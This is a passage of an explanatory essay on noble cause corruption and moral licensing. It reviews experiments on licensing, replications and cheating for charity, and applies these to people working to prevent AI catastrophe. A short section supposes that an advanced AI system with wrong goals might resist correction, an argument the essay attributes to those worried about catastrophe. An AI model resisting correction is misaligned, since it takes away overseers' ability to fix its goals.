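# Noble cause corruption and moral licensing: how belief in a good cause can lead to wrongdoing, and what this predicts for people trying to prevent AI catastrophe

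## The main terms and how they differ

Noble cause corruption means breaking rules or abusing power to achieve an end that the wrongdoer believes is good, rather than for private gain. The usual example comes from police work. A detective is sure that a suspect is a killer but cannot prove it, so he plants a bloodstained glove in the man's car, and a jury convicts. He does it to get a murderer off the street, and he may be right that the suspect is guilty.

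Criminologists, psychologists and management researchers have all studied how belief in a good cause can lead to wrongdoing, but mostly separately and with different terms. *Noble Cause Corruption Revisited* (2017), a review of the police research, compares its preferred term with 55 closely related concepts and attributes the field's slow progress partly to the lack of a clear common definition. The five main accounts are noble cause corruption, moral licensing, moral disengagement, moral conviction and escalation of commitment. People confuse them because each could explain the planted glove, but they differ on what else the detective would do and what would have stopped him.

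### Noble cause corruption and its neighbors

In noble cause corruption, the wrongdoing is a means to the good end. For example, a detective plants a glove in a suspect's car to get a conviction. Martinelli (2006), in *Unconstitutional Policing*, gives other examples, such as lying on the witness stand or in reports and misrepresenting facts to obtain a search warrant. If the cause is the only motive, the misconduct should be limited to acts that serve it, so a detective who frames people he believes are killers should still file honest expense claims.

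The word "noble" describes how the wrongdoer sees his purpose, not whether the purpose is good or excuses anything. Kleinig (2002), in *Rethinking Noble Cause Corruption*, points out that the label makes the act sound somewhat more respectable, much as "white lie" makes a lie sound less serious.

Ordinary corruption differs from noble cause corruption in its motive. If a rival gang had paid the detective to plant the glove, the act and the damage to the trial would be the same, but he would have done it for himself. A popular definition of corruption, the abuse of public power for private gain, covers only this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Corruption* rejects that definition partly because police who fabricate evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice corrupt their office even though they gain nothing by it. Harrison (1999), in *Noble Cause Corruption and Police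 Ethic*, rules out revenge as well as gain as a motive for noble cause corruption. Real motives are usually mixed. A murder conviction also brings a detective praise, and he may not know how much the praise influenced him.

Honest error is different. Suppose the glove is genuine but the law bars its use, and the detective submits it because a senior officer has wrongly told him that he may. The detective has damaged the trial without intending or foreseeing the damage, and nobody could reasonably have expected him to foresee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count this as corruption of any kind. A detective who plants a glove knows what he is doing to the trial, though he may be mistaken about whether it is right. He may also be wrong about who committed the murder, but that does not make the planting an honest error.

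Civil disobedience, like noble cause corruption, involves breaking a rule for a noble motive, but without concealment. In the usual philosophical sense, a person who commits civil disobedience breaks the law openly and without violence, for reasons of conscience, and accepts the legal consequences. A detective who published a sealed file on the suspect under his own name and waited for the prosecutor to charge him would come close. He could not plant the glove openly, because it helps to convict only as long as the court does not know where it came from.

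Calling an act noble cause corruption does not settle whether it was justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who bribes an immigration official so that a friend can enter the country for life-saving hospital treatment. Corrupting the official is wrong, but the briber may still have done the right thing, all things considered.

### Four other accounts of the planted glove

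"Noble cause corruption" classifies acts by their motive. It does little to explain how a detective who thinks it wrong to frame people comes to do it. The other four accounts each describe a psychological process, and more than one could influence the same detective.

Moral licensing is the proposed effect that doing something good makes a person more likely to do something bad afterwards. On this account, the detective's earlier good conduct helps explain what he did with the glove. *Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) distinguishes two ways this could happen. With moral credits, good deeds build up a balance, as in a bank account, and the person draws on it to do something he still recognizes as wrong. With moral credentials, his good record changes how he interprets the new act. He has shown that he is fair, so he concludes that what he is doing cannot be unfair. Unlike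 credits, credentials are not used up, so they can cover any number of acts, provided that each is open to an innocent interpretation.

Credentials would not help the detective much, because planting a glove cannot be interpreted innocently. Credits may not help him either. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* that theorists do not expect a good deed to license a blatant wrong in the same domain, because the person would look like a hypocrite. Years of scrupulous police work should therefore not license planting the glove, though they might license some padding of his expense claims. Years of coaching a youth football team might license planting the glove. Licensing thus typically involves a wrong that is unrelated to the good deed and does nothing for the cause. In a milder form, the person merely does less good than he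 otherwise would.

The opposite pattern is moral consistency, in which a good act makes further good acts more likely. For example, a detective who once refuses to slant his testimony comes to see himself as someone who doesn't do that, so he refuses again. Ferguson and colleagues also use the term for runs of bad acts, but here it refers only to good ones.

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the ways people stop their own moral standards from restraining harmful conduct. The detective still believes that fabricating evidence is wrong, and would arrest a colleague who did it for money, but he feels no guilt about doing it himself this time. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) sets out eight mechanisms, and several fit the detective. He tells himself that he is protecting the next victim, calls the fabrication "firming up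 the case", and thinks planting a glove is trivial compared with murder. In Bandura's theory, appealing to a worthy purpose has an especially strong effect because it both removes guilt and leads the person to approve of himself for conduct he would otherwise condemn. But disengagement does not require a noble cause. A detective who planted the glove on his captain's orders, and felt that the captain was responsible, would be just as disengaged.

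Moral conviction means holding an attitude as a matter of fundamental right and wrong, not of taste or convention. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates convention with the side of the road on which people drive, since driving on the left is wrong in the United States but fine in Britain. Suppose the detective sees the rules of evidence as roughly that kind of convention, set by some authority, and the punishment of murderers as an absolute. When the two conflict, he cares more about the outcome than the procedure. Psychologists use the term "moral mandate effect" for this tendency of people with a strong moral conviction to judge a procedure by whether it gives the outcome they think right. The detective would consider a trial fair if it convicted the killer, but would take an acquittal as proof that the courts are broken.

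Conviction in this sense differs from certainty, because the detective could be certain that the man did it and still see the case as routine work. The moral mandate effect is mainly a claim about what people accept, so it applies to bystanders as much as to wrongdoers. It would help explain why the partner who saw the detective put the glove in the car kept quiet.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. The detective has spent two years on this suspect, promised the victim's family an arrest, and stretched the truth a little in an early warrant application. If the case collapses, the two years were wasted and somebody will reread that application. So he plants the glove, and later he will have to lie about it. He commits each new wrong to protect what he has already invested. Sleesman, in *When it comes to decisions,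 breaking up is hard to do*, describes people investing time, money, emotion and their sense of who they are in a course of action that goes badly. Their sense of who they are may be the hardest of these to give up.

A change to the story shows how escalation differs from the rest. Suppose that a week before the trial, good evidence turns up against a different man. A detective who cares only about catching the killer would drop the case against the original suspect, while one driven by escalation would have even more reason to plant the glove.

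### What each account predicts

The table lists what follows from each account. Some entries are inferences that the theorists did not state. The last column lists remedies that should work if the account is right, but they are not proven.

| Account | Must the wrong serve the cause? | Does being watched matter? | Does the effect grow with the stakes? | What should reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
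| Noble cause corruption | Yes | Yes, if the watcher could expose or stop the act | Yes | Checks that make discovery likely; supervisors who enforce the rules |
| Moral licensing | No | Disputed | No; it depends on past good deeds | Seeing a good deed as a commitment, not as progress already made |
| Moral disengagement | No, though a cause makes a powerful excuse | Partly; other people's disapproval can still restrain when conscience does not | Yes, when a greater threat makes the harm look small | Plain words for the act; clear personal responsibility; outside safeguards |
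| Moral conviction | Yes | Little | It grows with the strength of the conviction, which is not the same thing | Doubt about which outcome is right |
| Escalation of commitment | No; it must protect what has already gone in | Yes, but possibly in either direction | It grows with past investment, not with what is at stake ahead | Giving the decision to someone who did not start the project |

Observation should deter any secret wrong, whatever the motive, since a detective does not plant a glove in front of an inspector. The column on being watched covers whether observation also changes the wish to do wrong, and the accounts disagree about this. Merritt and colleagues argue that licensing is not only about managing one's reputation, because people also want to reassure themselves that they are good. That motive would operate even with no one watching. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in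 *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, start from theories of reputation and predict a larger effect when someone is watching, because only an audience can give credit for the good deed. Being watched should make little difference to moral conviction, which Skitka and colleagues describe as resistant to pressure from peers and authorities, even in public. An audience could either reduce or increase escalation. Having to answer to others may make a detective more careful, or it may make it more humiliating to admit that he was wrong.

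The remedies can also conflict. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review of theories of licensing, concludes that people tend to stay consistent when they think abstractly about how a good act connects to their values, and tend toward licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. This seems to favor reminding detectives of what they stand for, but if that is getting killers off the street, the accounts based on noble cause corruption and on moral conviction both suggest that the reminder could make matters worse. Martinelli recommends internal checks to catch violations and training in constitutional and professional values, which makes the rules themselves part of what officers are supposed to value. He blames the misconduct on arrogance among officers and on supervisors too timid to hold them to account, and reminding officers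 of their mission would not address the failure of supervision.

### Effect size, correlation and publication bias

Much of the evidence on these accounts comes from experiments, and three statistical ideas are enough to follow it.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. If one group of officers averages 55 on a scale of willingness to bend the rules, another group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. Another effect size, *g*, is nearly the same but includes a small correction for small samples. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even at 0.5, the groups overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of the higher group score above the lower group's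 average, compared with 50 percent if the two averages were equal.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things vary together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. A correlation between moral conviction and tolerance of planted evidence would not show that the conviction causes the tolerance. The tolerance could cause the conviction, or another trait could cause both. An experiment that randomly assigns people to groups is much better at ruling out these alternatives.

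Publication bias is the distortion that arises when journals and researchers publish positive results more often than null results. It inflates estimates of effects, especially in small studies. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference passes the usual test of statistical significance only if the observed *d* is about 0.64 or more. If the true effect is 0.2 and only significant results are published, every published study of that size that finds the effect will report it as at least three times too large. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, will also exaggerate the effect unless the researchers correct for the bias. The correction methods depend on assumptions, and different methods can give quite different answers from the same data.

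### Why the question arises for AI

An AI catastrophe here means human extinction or a comparably large and lasting disaster caused by advanced AI. People who think one is likely enough to act on mostly reason as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at most tasks, including designing better AI. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and cannot reliably confirm what goals the training has produced. A system with the wrong goals and superior abilities might resist correction, and competition between developers leaves little time to find out whether it would. Others worry more about people using such systems to make weapons. Many experts reject steps in this reasoning or think the danger is remote.

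Two groups focus their work on the danger. One is companies that build AI in the name of safety, arguing that someone will build it anyway and that careful people should get there first. They are examples of a mission-driven organization, one that presents a public benefit, not only profit, as its reason for existing. The other is activists who want the building stopped. The two groups disagree about almost everything except how much is at stake, and a person in either could face the detective's temptation. A company manager might bury a worrying test result to avoid losing ground to a less careful rival. An activist might overstate the evidence or break into a laboratory. Whether the catastrophe is really coming matters a great deal to how we should judge such acts, but much less to whether people will commit them, since the detective plants the glove because of what he believes. If noble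 cause corruption grows with the stakes, people who believe that everyone's life depends on their success should be more tempted than any detective. Moral licensing gives no such reason to expect worse of them than of anyone else who has done good deeds.

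## Experiments on whether good deeds license bad ones

Psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments on moral licensing since 2001, and most have the same structure. Some participants do, recall or imagine something good, while others do something neutral. Everyone then gets a chance to behave badly or ungenerously. If the first group behaves worse, the researchers count the difference as licensing. The early results were striking, but most attempts to repeat them have failed, and corrections for publication bias have removed much or all of the average effect.

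### The founding experiments

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the first licensing experiments in 2001, on prejudice in hiring. In one, participants judged whether crude statements about women, such as "most women are not smart", were right or wrong, which gave them a chance to show that they were not sexist. In another, participants chose among applicants for a consulting job, and for some of them the outstanding applicant was a woman or a Black man. In both experiments, participants then considered a job in a workplace that seemed hostile to women or to Black people, and said whether a man or a white person would be better suited to it. Participants who had already shown that they were not prejudiced were more willing to favor the man or the white person.

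The hostile workplace gave them a respectable reason for the preference, since they could tell themselves they were sparing a Black employee from abuse. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, put the effects in these experiments between *d* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.91. The two largest effects came from comparisons of only 21 and 19 people.

Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin tested generosity in 2009. They told participants that the study was about handwriting, then had them copy out nine words and use them in a short story about themselves. One group's words were flattering traits, and another's were neutral. When later asked to pledge a small donation to charity, the group with flattering words pledged less than the group with neutral ones. In a follow-up, participants imagined managing a factory that had agreed with its competitors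 to run pollution filters 60 percent of the time, and those given flattering words chose to run the filters less. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) puts both effects at about *d* = 0.6. But each group had only 14 to 17 people, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the donations ran from −0.11 to 1.35, so the data were compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

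In 2010, Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong had participants shop in a simulated online store that sold either environmentally friendly or ordinary products. Those who bought green products then shared less money with a stranger than those who bought ordinary ones. In a separate experiment, green shoppers also cheated and stole more on a task for which they paid themselves. Blanken and colleagues calculated effect sizes of 0.29 for sharing and 0.53 for cheating and stealing. Of the three teams' results, these are the closest to the popular idea of licensing, in which a small good deed in one part of life excuses real wrongdoing in another.

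### How the estimate shrank

By the end of 2014, there were enough studies to average. Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 comparisons with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31, a little below what is typical in social psychology. They also calculated how many participants an experiment needs to detect an effect of that size. Many of the experiments they had pooled had fewer, which casts doubt on those results.

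The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*². The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80 percent. With *d* = 0.31, this comes to 15.68 / 0.096, or about 163 per group, so an experiment needs about 330 people in all. The average comparison had 81, or roughly 40 per group. Blanken and colleagues calculated that the studies had on average only a 28 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

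When most experiments are expected to miss an effect but most published ones report it, many of the misses have probably gone unpublished. The averages fit this pattern, with a mean effect of 0.43 in published comparisons and 0.11 in unpublished ones.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalyzed the data from earlier meta-analyses using two corrections for this bias. The first extrapolates from how the reported effect grows as studies get less precise to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study. It gave −0.05, which means no licensing. The second estimates how much less often nonsignificant results are published, adjusts for the missing ones, and gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the lower figure might be too low and found signs that the higher one was too high. Even if 0.18 were right, a new experiment would need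 about 485 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

The early meta-analyses also favored licensing by leaving out experiments, and conditions within experiments, in which the original researchers had not predicted it. Ferguson and colleagues dropped that restriction and pooled 217 effects from 31,242 people. Their data included decades of research on the "foot in the door" technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. The average effect was 0.04, but that figure means little because it combines two literatures that tend to find opposite effects.

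Ferguson and colleagues found a reliable licensing effect in studies that measured bad acts, such as cheating (*g* = 0.25), but not in studies that measured failures to do good, such as not giving. The two correction methods also reduced this effect to nearly zero (−0.04 and 0.004). Ferguson and colleagues do not treat these corrected figures as the true effect, but they advise other researchers to assume that it is smaller than 0.25.

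The evidence for consistency, where one good deed leads to another, was stronger. In the foot-in-the-door studies that used requests to help, donate or volunteer, agreeing once made people more likely to agree again, with an effect of 0.44, and correcting for publication bias did not reduce it. In one such study, people who had agreed to promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. However, unpublished studies from the 1970s and 1980s are hard to find, which weakens this evidence. The studies also looked at whether one good deed leads to another of the same kind, and did not test whether good deeds keep people from cheating.

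### Repeating the experiments

Statistical corrections are guesses about studies that nobody has seen. A more direct check is to run the old experiments again with more people.

*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* repeated the charity experiments using the original materials, with 105 and 150 Dutch students and then with 940 Americans online, and found no licensing in any of the three studies. Pooling these results with the originals gave *d* = 0.07, with an interval that included zero. Around half of the participants had not followed the instructions, for example by writing about somebody else, but excluding them did not produce licensing either. In the large online study, people who had written about their *bad* traits gave more than the others, as if to make up for them. A 2019 attempt by Urban and colleagues to reproduce the effect of green shopping on cheating also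 failed, as Ferguson and colleagues report.

In 2016 Many Labs, a project in which many laboratories run the same study, repeated the hiring experiment with the statements about women on more than 3,000 people and found an effect of 0.15. Ferguson and colleagues compared this with 0.87 in the original experiment, but Blanken and colleagues had calculated only 0.26 for it, so the drop may be smaller than that comparison suggests. The original team replied in *Be careful what you wish for* (2016) that their theory had predicted only an overall effect of credentials. Many Labs had failed to reproduce a difference between men and women, but the team said they had never predicted one. On that view, Many Labs confirmed the theory but found a small effect.

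Xiao and colleagues (2024) later repeated the experiment with the two jobs in *Licensing via Credentials*, a registered report, meaning that reviewers accepted the plan before anyone collected data and the result could not affect whether the study was published. They found no support for a consistent credential effect. FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the attempt as failed.

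Researchers might have picked these famous studies to replicate because they looked weak. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues avoided that problem in *Moral Licensing* by choosing experiments at random. Their audit, which grew out of a doctoral seminar at Berkeley, started from 224 articles, kept about 110 experiments that could run online, and drew 22 of them. They registered their methods in advance and used samples two and a half times the size of the originals. Some experiments tested two predictions, so the audit covered 25 findings.

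| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| Neither | 24% | 72% |

The 8 percent represents two of the 25 findings, one of which was only marginally significant. Both concerned plainly bad behavior (underreporting income and a set of immoral acts), which fits the pattern Ferguson and colleagues found. The consistency results came from experiments on the environment and on charitable giving.

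The 72 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The typical original study had only an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one the replicators measured. By a rough calculation, a sample two and a half times as large raises that chance to only about 20 percent. The audit therefore cannot rule out a small licensing effect, but it does show that typical published findings of licensing are unreliable and that any effect is usually too small for experiments of this size to detect.

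### Does licensing need an audience?

Every replication in the audit ran online, as did the large study of charitable giving and the registered hiring study. People who defend the licensing effect can argue that online studies are badly suited to finding it, because a person alone at a screen has nobody watching who could give them credit for a good deed.

Rotella and colleagues tested this idea on 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders rated how visible each participant's actions were to other people. The ratings ranged from nobody watching, through sharing a room with others, to answering the experimenter directly. The estimates below are effect sizes (*g*), and positive values mean licensing.

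| Was anyone watching? | Comparisons | People | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others present, but not clearly watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The coders could not tell whether anyone was watching in some experiments, so the rows do not add up to the full total. Most participants were in experiments where nobody was watching, and there the licensing effect disappeared after correction. The corrected effect was medium-sized in experiments where somebody clearly was watching, and Rotella and colleagues calculated that the data favored an effect over no effect by about nine to one.

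That bottom row is the best evidence that moral licensing exists, but it is based on only 546 people. Its comparisons averaged about 50 participants each, even fewer than the early studies that Blanken and colleagues found too small. The interval around 0.51 runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The estimate fell to between 0.22 and 0.47 under different starting assumptions, and in one of six such checks the evidence no longer favored an effect. The watched and unwatched experiments may also differ in other ways, because nobody assigned them to be one or the other. Rotella and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is correlational and call for large experiments that vary observation directly.

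The few experiments that have varied who could see participants' choices have had conflicting results. According to Ferguson and colleagues, one team found licensing only when both the good deed and the later choice were public, while another found it only when participants believed the later choice was private. In their hiring experiments, Monin and Miller found licensing whether or not the same experimenter saw both decisions.

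Rotella and colleagues explain licensing by saying that a good reputation takes more effort to build than to keep, so somebody who has earned one can behave slightly less well in front of the same people without losing it. They do not expect anyone to steal a car after giving to charity. If they are right, licensing would be a poor explanation of serious misconduct, most of which is secret. The detective who plants the glove hides it from the people whose good opinion he has earned, so he is not relying on them to forgive it. On their account, his good record should instead lead to minor lapses that those people can see, such as arriving late or skipping some paperwork.

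### Credits and credentials

The founding experiments fit different explanations of licensing. In the shopping experiment, participants seem to have used moral credits from buying green products to offset stealing from the experimenter, since the theft was unrelated to the purchase and hard to see as anything but theft. The hiring result looks like moral credentials, because participants who had shown that they were not prejudiced could see their preference for a white candidate as a sensible response to a hostile workplace.

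Ferguson and colleagues tested predictions they derived from both explanations against the pooled studies. The credits explanation predicts no licensing of open hypocrisy, meaning a plain wrong in the same domain as the good deed, but the 22 comparisons of this kind showed licensing of 0.25. In the 132 comparisons where the explanation allows licensing, the average was −0.03. The credentials explanation predicts the strongest licensing when the later act is ambiguous and in the same domain, but the 87 comparisons of this kind showed slight consistency, at −0.16.

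The results depend heavily on what counts as ambiguous. Ferguson and colleagues first treated failures to do good as ambiguous and bad acts as blatant. This wrongly classed the hiring experiments as blatant, even though they were designed to give participants an innocent excuse. When the team recoded the experiments, the licensing among supposed hypocrites disappeared, but only five comparisons were left in that group. Licensing still did not appear where either theory predicted it. Rotella and colleagues rated ambiguity on their own scale and found that it made no difference to the size of the effect. These tests are rough because they sort experiments designed for other purposes. Only one experiment in the literature had varied ambiguity directly.

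The original evidence for credentials also has a gap. The theory is about how people interpret what they do, but Monin and Miller measured only which candidate their participants preferred, and a shift in preference does not show that anyone interpreted the choice differently. Ethan Meyers raised this objection when he reviewed the plan for the registered replication. Chambers (2023) published the reviews in *Revisiting moral licensing*, along with the decision to accept the plan. Xiao and colleagues agreed to ask participants directly whether the choices were prejudiced.

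Ferguson and colleagues also tested an idea close to the one in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, that thinking about values leads to consistency and thinking about concrete accomplishments leads to licensing. They sorted 210 comparisons into these two categories and got averages of −0.06 and 0.04, which did not reliably differ. This weakens the case for encouraging people to see a good deed as a commitment.

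A simpler possibility is that people who want to do something tempting look for an excuse, and a recent good deed can serve as one. Ferguson and colleagues offer this as a speculative explanation of why licensing shows up more for cheating, which gains people money, than for declining to give, which only lets them keep what they have. If this is right, the good deed does not cause the temptation, and someone who hadn't done one might find another excuse.

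### A charitable employer

Almost all of this evidence comes from participants who knew they were in a study. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested a related idea on people who thought they were just doing a job. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017), they describe hiring more than 3,000 workers and telling some of them about the firm's charitable giving. About 20 percent more workers shirked their main duty at the firm's expense when they had been told about the giving. List and Momeni ran further versions of the experiment to find out why, and concluded that moral licensing was at work.

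Of the licensing experiments, this one bears most obviously on mission-driven organizations, whose staff constantly hear about the good their organization does. It was also large, and the workers earned real wages. But the employer did the good deed, so the workers had earned no moral credit or credentials of their own. For that reason, Rotella and colleagues excluded experiments on licensing through other people's good deeds from their meta-analysis. Workers might also have concluded that a firm with money to give away could afford a little shirking, or would be slow to punish it.

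The workers' misconduct harmed the firm and did not help the charity. By analogy, staff at a company that advertises its mission might pad their timesheets more often. The experiment is not evidence that they would falsify a safety test to protect the mission.

### What the experiments leave out

The stakes in licensing experiments are small. Participants take a few extra coins, pledge a smaller donation or say whom they would hire for a hypothetical job. Of the 109 comparisons that Rotella and colleagues could classify, 85 used a hypothetical outcome and 24 used real money. In 2022, Bahník and Vranka reported no evidence of licensing in a laboratory task where participants could take bribes, which is closer to what people usually mean by corruption.

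The good deeds are small as well, and mostly not the participants' own idea. A researcher tells people to describe their virtues or shop in a green store, then gives them a chance to misbehave a few minutes later. Ferguson and colleagues included only experiments in which both happened in a single session, because anything people did in between might affect the result. No experiment has randomly assigned people to work on a cause for ten years and then measured how they behaved. Such a career might build up a much larger license than an hour in a laboratory, or it might make honesty part of how people see themselves, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

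The later wrong in these experiments also does nothing for the earlier cause. Stealing from an experimenter does not help the environment, and preferring a white candidate does not make hiring fairer. In noble cause corruption, the wrong serves the cause. Even a large and reliable licensing effect would therefore not show that people lie for a cause they believe in, and the weakness of the effect is no evidence that they don't. To test whether they do, researchers have to give people a chance to cheat for somebody else's benefit.

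## Experiments on cheating and lying for the benefit of others

These experiments are the closest laboratory match to noble cause corruption because the cheating itself produces the good. A participant who overstates a die roll sends more money to a charity, much as a detective who plants a glove gets a conviction. The best-controlled study found that people cheat less when a charity gets all the money than when they keep some of it. Some evidence suggests that a good cause makes people more willing to cheat when they also profit, but the studies conflict.

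### The standard tasks

Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) introduced the most common task. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number. They earned that number of Swiss francs, except that a 6 paid nothing. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports should spread evenly over the six numbers, so an excess of the best-paid numbers shows how much the group lied. About a fifth of participants lied as much as they could, and about 39 percent appeared to be completely honest. Most later versions pay the most for a 6.

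In the puzzle task, participants search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to exactly 10. When time runs out, they count their own correct answers and pay themselves accordingly. Researchers either compare the claimed scores with those of a group whose answers they check, or secretly trace each person's real score.

In a sender-receiver game, the sender knows how much each option would pay both players. The receiver doesn't, and must choose an option based only on the sender's message. A lie usually earns the sender money at the receiver's expense.

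In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) pooled 44,050 choices from these tasks and a coin-flip version of the die roll. They estimated that about half of participants lied in each task except coin flips, where 30 percent did. Most liars lied less than they could have. In the puzzle task, for example, participants claimed to have solved only 17 percent of the puzzles they had left unsolved. These estimates are rough, since they also found signs of publication bias. In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) also objected that even the coin-flip studies differ too much for their average to mean anything.

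Research misconduct is a worse problem for this field than publication bias. Two of its best-known researchers, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty pledges that *PNAS* retracted in 2021, after Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the data in one of its experiments. Ariely had obtained the data from an insurance company and denies fabricating them. Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in several papers, and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies committing misconduct. Their 2013 paper with Shahar Ayal, probably the most cited work on cheating for others, reported that people cheat more when others also benefit, and feel less guilty about it. Those claims need support from other researchers.

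### Cheating for charity

In 2012, Alan Lewis and colleagues had students roll a die for a cancer charity instead of for themselves. The British Psychological Society reported that 24.5 percent claimed to have rolled a six, against the 17 percent expected from a fair die, and that the researchers estimated 9 percent had lied. This was more than in an earlier study where people played for their own money, so the society concluded that people find it more acceptable to cheat for charity. But the study by Lewis and colleagues did not include a group playing for personal gain.

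Chua, Chang and Riambau (2022), in *Lying behavior when payoffs are shared with charity*, added that group and came to the opposite conclusion. They randomly assigned 524 people in Singapore to keep all, some or none of the payoff from a die roll, then sent them one at a time into a private room to roll the die. The rest of the payoff went to a charity the participant chose from a list of five, and the experimenters made the donation in front of them.

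| Share the participant kept | Reported a six | Estimated to have lied, of those with a reason to | Admitted lying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 25% | 1 person |
| 90% | 32% | 21% | 5 people |
| 50% | 28% | 25% | 6 people |
| 10% | 25% | 29% | 8 people |
| 0% | 25% | 10% | 3 people |

Playing for charity did not lead more people to lie, or to tell bigger lies, than playing for themselves. When everything went to charity, 24.5 percent reported a six, the same share as in Lewis's study, compared with 32 percent of those who kept everything. The difference is clearer in reports of a one. Only 5 of the 108 people playing for themselves reported a one, where chance would give 18. In the charity group, 18 of 102 did, where chance would give 17.

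The last two rows of the table matter most for noble cause corruption. Both groups could send nearly the same amount to charity by lying. If people lied for the charity's sake, the two groups should have lied about equally often. But people who kept a tenth for themselves seem to have lied nearly three times as often. Each group had only about 100 people, so each estimate of lying could easily be off by 14 percentage points.

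Other experiments have had conflicting results. According to Chua and colleagues, experiments by Scott Wiltermuth in 2011 and by Klein and colleagues in 2017 also found less lying when only other participants benefited, but Lupoli and colleagues found in 2017 that people lied for charity about as much as for themselves. Wiltermuth found the most lying when people split the proceeds with somebody else, but Chua and colleagues did not. Chua and colleagues suggest that Wiltermuth's participants may have wanted to look clever, because they reported scores on a test of skill rather than die rolls.

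A newer experiment supports the idea that charity makes selfish cheating easier. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026) had 144 people, mostly Hungarian students, play with a computer program that they were told was a partner at another university. The program reported a die roll, then the participant rolled and reported, and both would earn money if the numbers matched. For half of the participants, a match also triggered a small donation to a charity they had chosen, at no cost to them. Honest reporting would produce an average of 3.3 matches over 20 rounds. Participants with no charity reported a median of 3, and those with a charity reported a median of 4 or 5, depending on how honest the partner seemed. The researchers could detect cheating only in the charity groups.

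Chua and colleagues took the donation out of the participant's winnings, while Mokos and colleagues added it on top. That could explain why only the experiment by Mokos and colleagues found that charity increased cheating, but each of its four groups had just 36 people. If the result holds up, a good cause is more effective as an excuse to lie for personal gain than as a reason to lie when there is nothing to gain personally. That would matter for people like the detective, who also stand to gain from what they do for the cause.

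It is less clear whether people feel less guilty. Kobis et al. (2019) describe a theory that guilt is weaker when the victim is abstract and somebody else shares the benefit. Mokos and colleagues think relief from guilt explains their result, but they did not measure guilt. Chua and colleagues estimated that only 1 in 30 liars who kept all the money admitted lying, compared with about 1 in 4 in the other groups. This suggests that a lie is easier to confess when a charity benefits, but the comparison is based on only 1 confession among those who kept all the money and between 3 and 8 in each of the other groups (see table).

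### Cheating with a partner

Effects are much larger in experiments where two people cheat together. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi devised the matching game for two real players in 2015. Pairs reported an average of 16.3 matches in 20 rounds, according to Pacific Standard's *We are all dirty dirty liars*.

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, pooled 123 experimental conditions with 10,923 people, from this game and others. In the matching game, when both players earned the same amount, the second player reported a match in 52 percent of rounds, well below the 82 percent in the original study but three times what honest players would report. Across all the games, groups took on average about 36 percent of the extra money they could have gained by lying as much as possible. Nineteen of the conditions came from papers that Gino co-wrote, but Leib and colleagues left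 these out when they analyzed what makes groups lie more or less.

Leib and colleagues cite several experiments in which people lied more together than alone, but they did not pool such comparisons. People may lie more together because they want to help their partner, or because a partner who also lies makes lying feel normal. Leib and colleagues' data give some support to the second explanation. When the first player reported a six in every round, 68 percent of second players matched every time, compared with 26 percent otherwise. Researchers mostly assigned partners, so liars choosing each other is unlikely to explain the difference. Mokos and colleagues, however, found no clear effect of a dishonest partner.

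Groups' gains from lying were about 17 percentage points lower when their lies cost other participants or a charity money, instead of only the experimenter. This difference was clear only in games where group members reported at the same time, and the estimate for turn-taking games was in the opposite direction. Writing for a general audience, Leib recommends making the harm more prominent to groups tempted to lie. That might help more with teams who haven't thought about whom their lies harm than with people who have weighed the harm and decided that the cause is worth it.

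Winning money for a teammate is hardly a noble cause, and in most of these games the players also earned money themselves. The experiments are still relevant because serious deception for an organization usually takes several people, as when Volkswagen's engineers worked together to rig emissions tests.

### How people judge helpful lies

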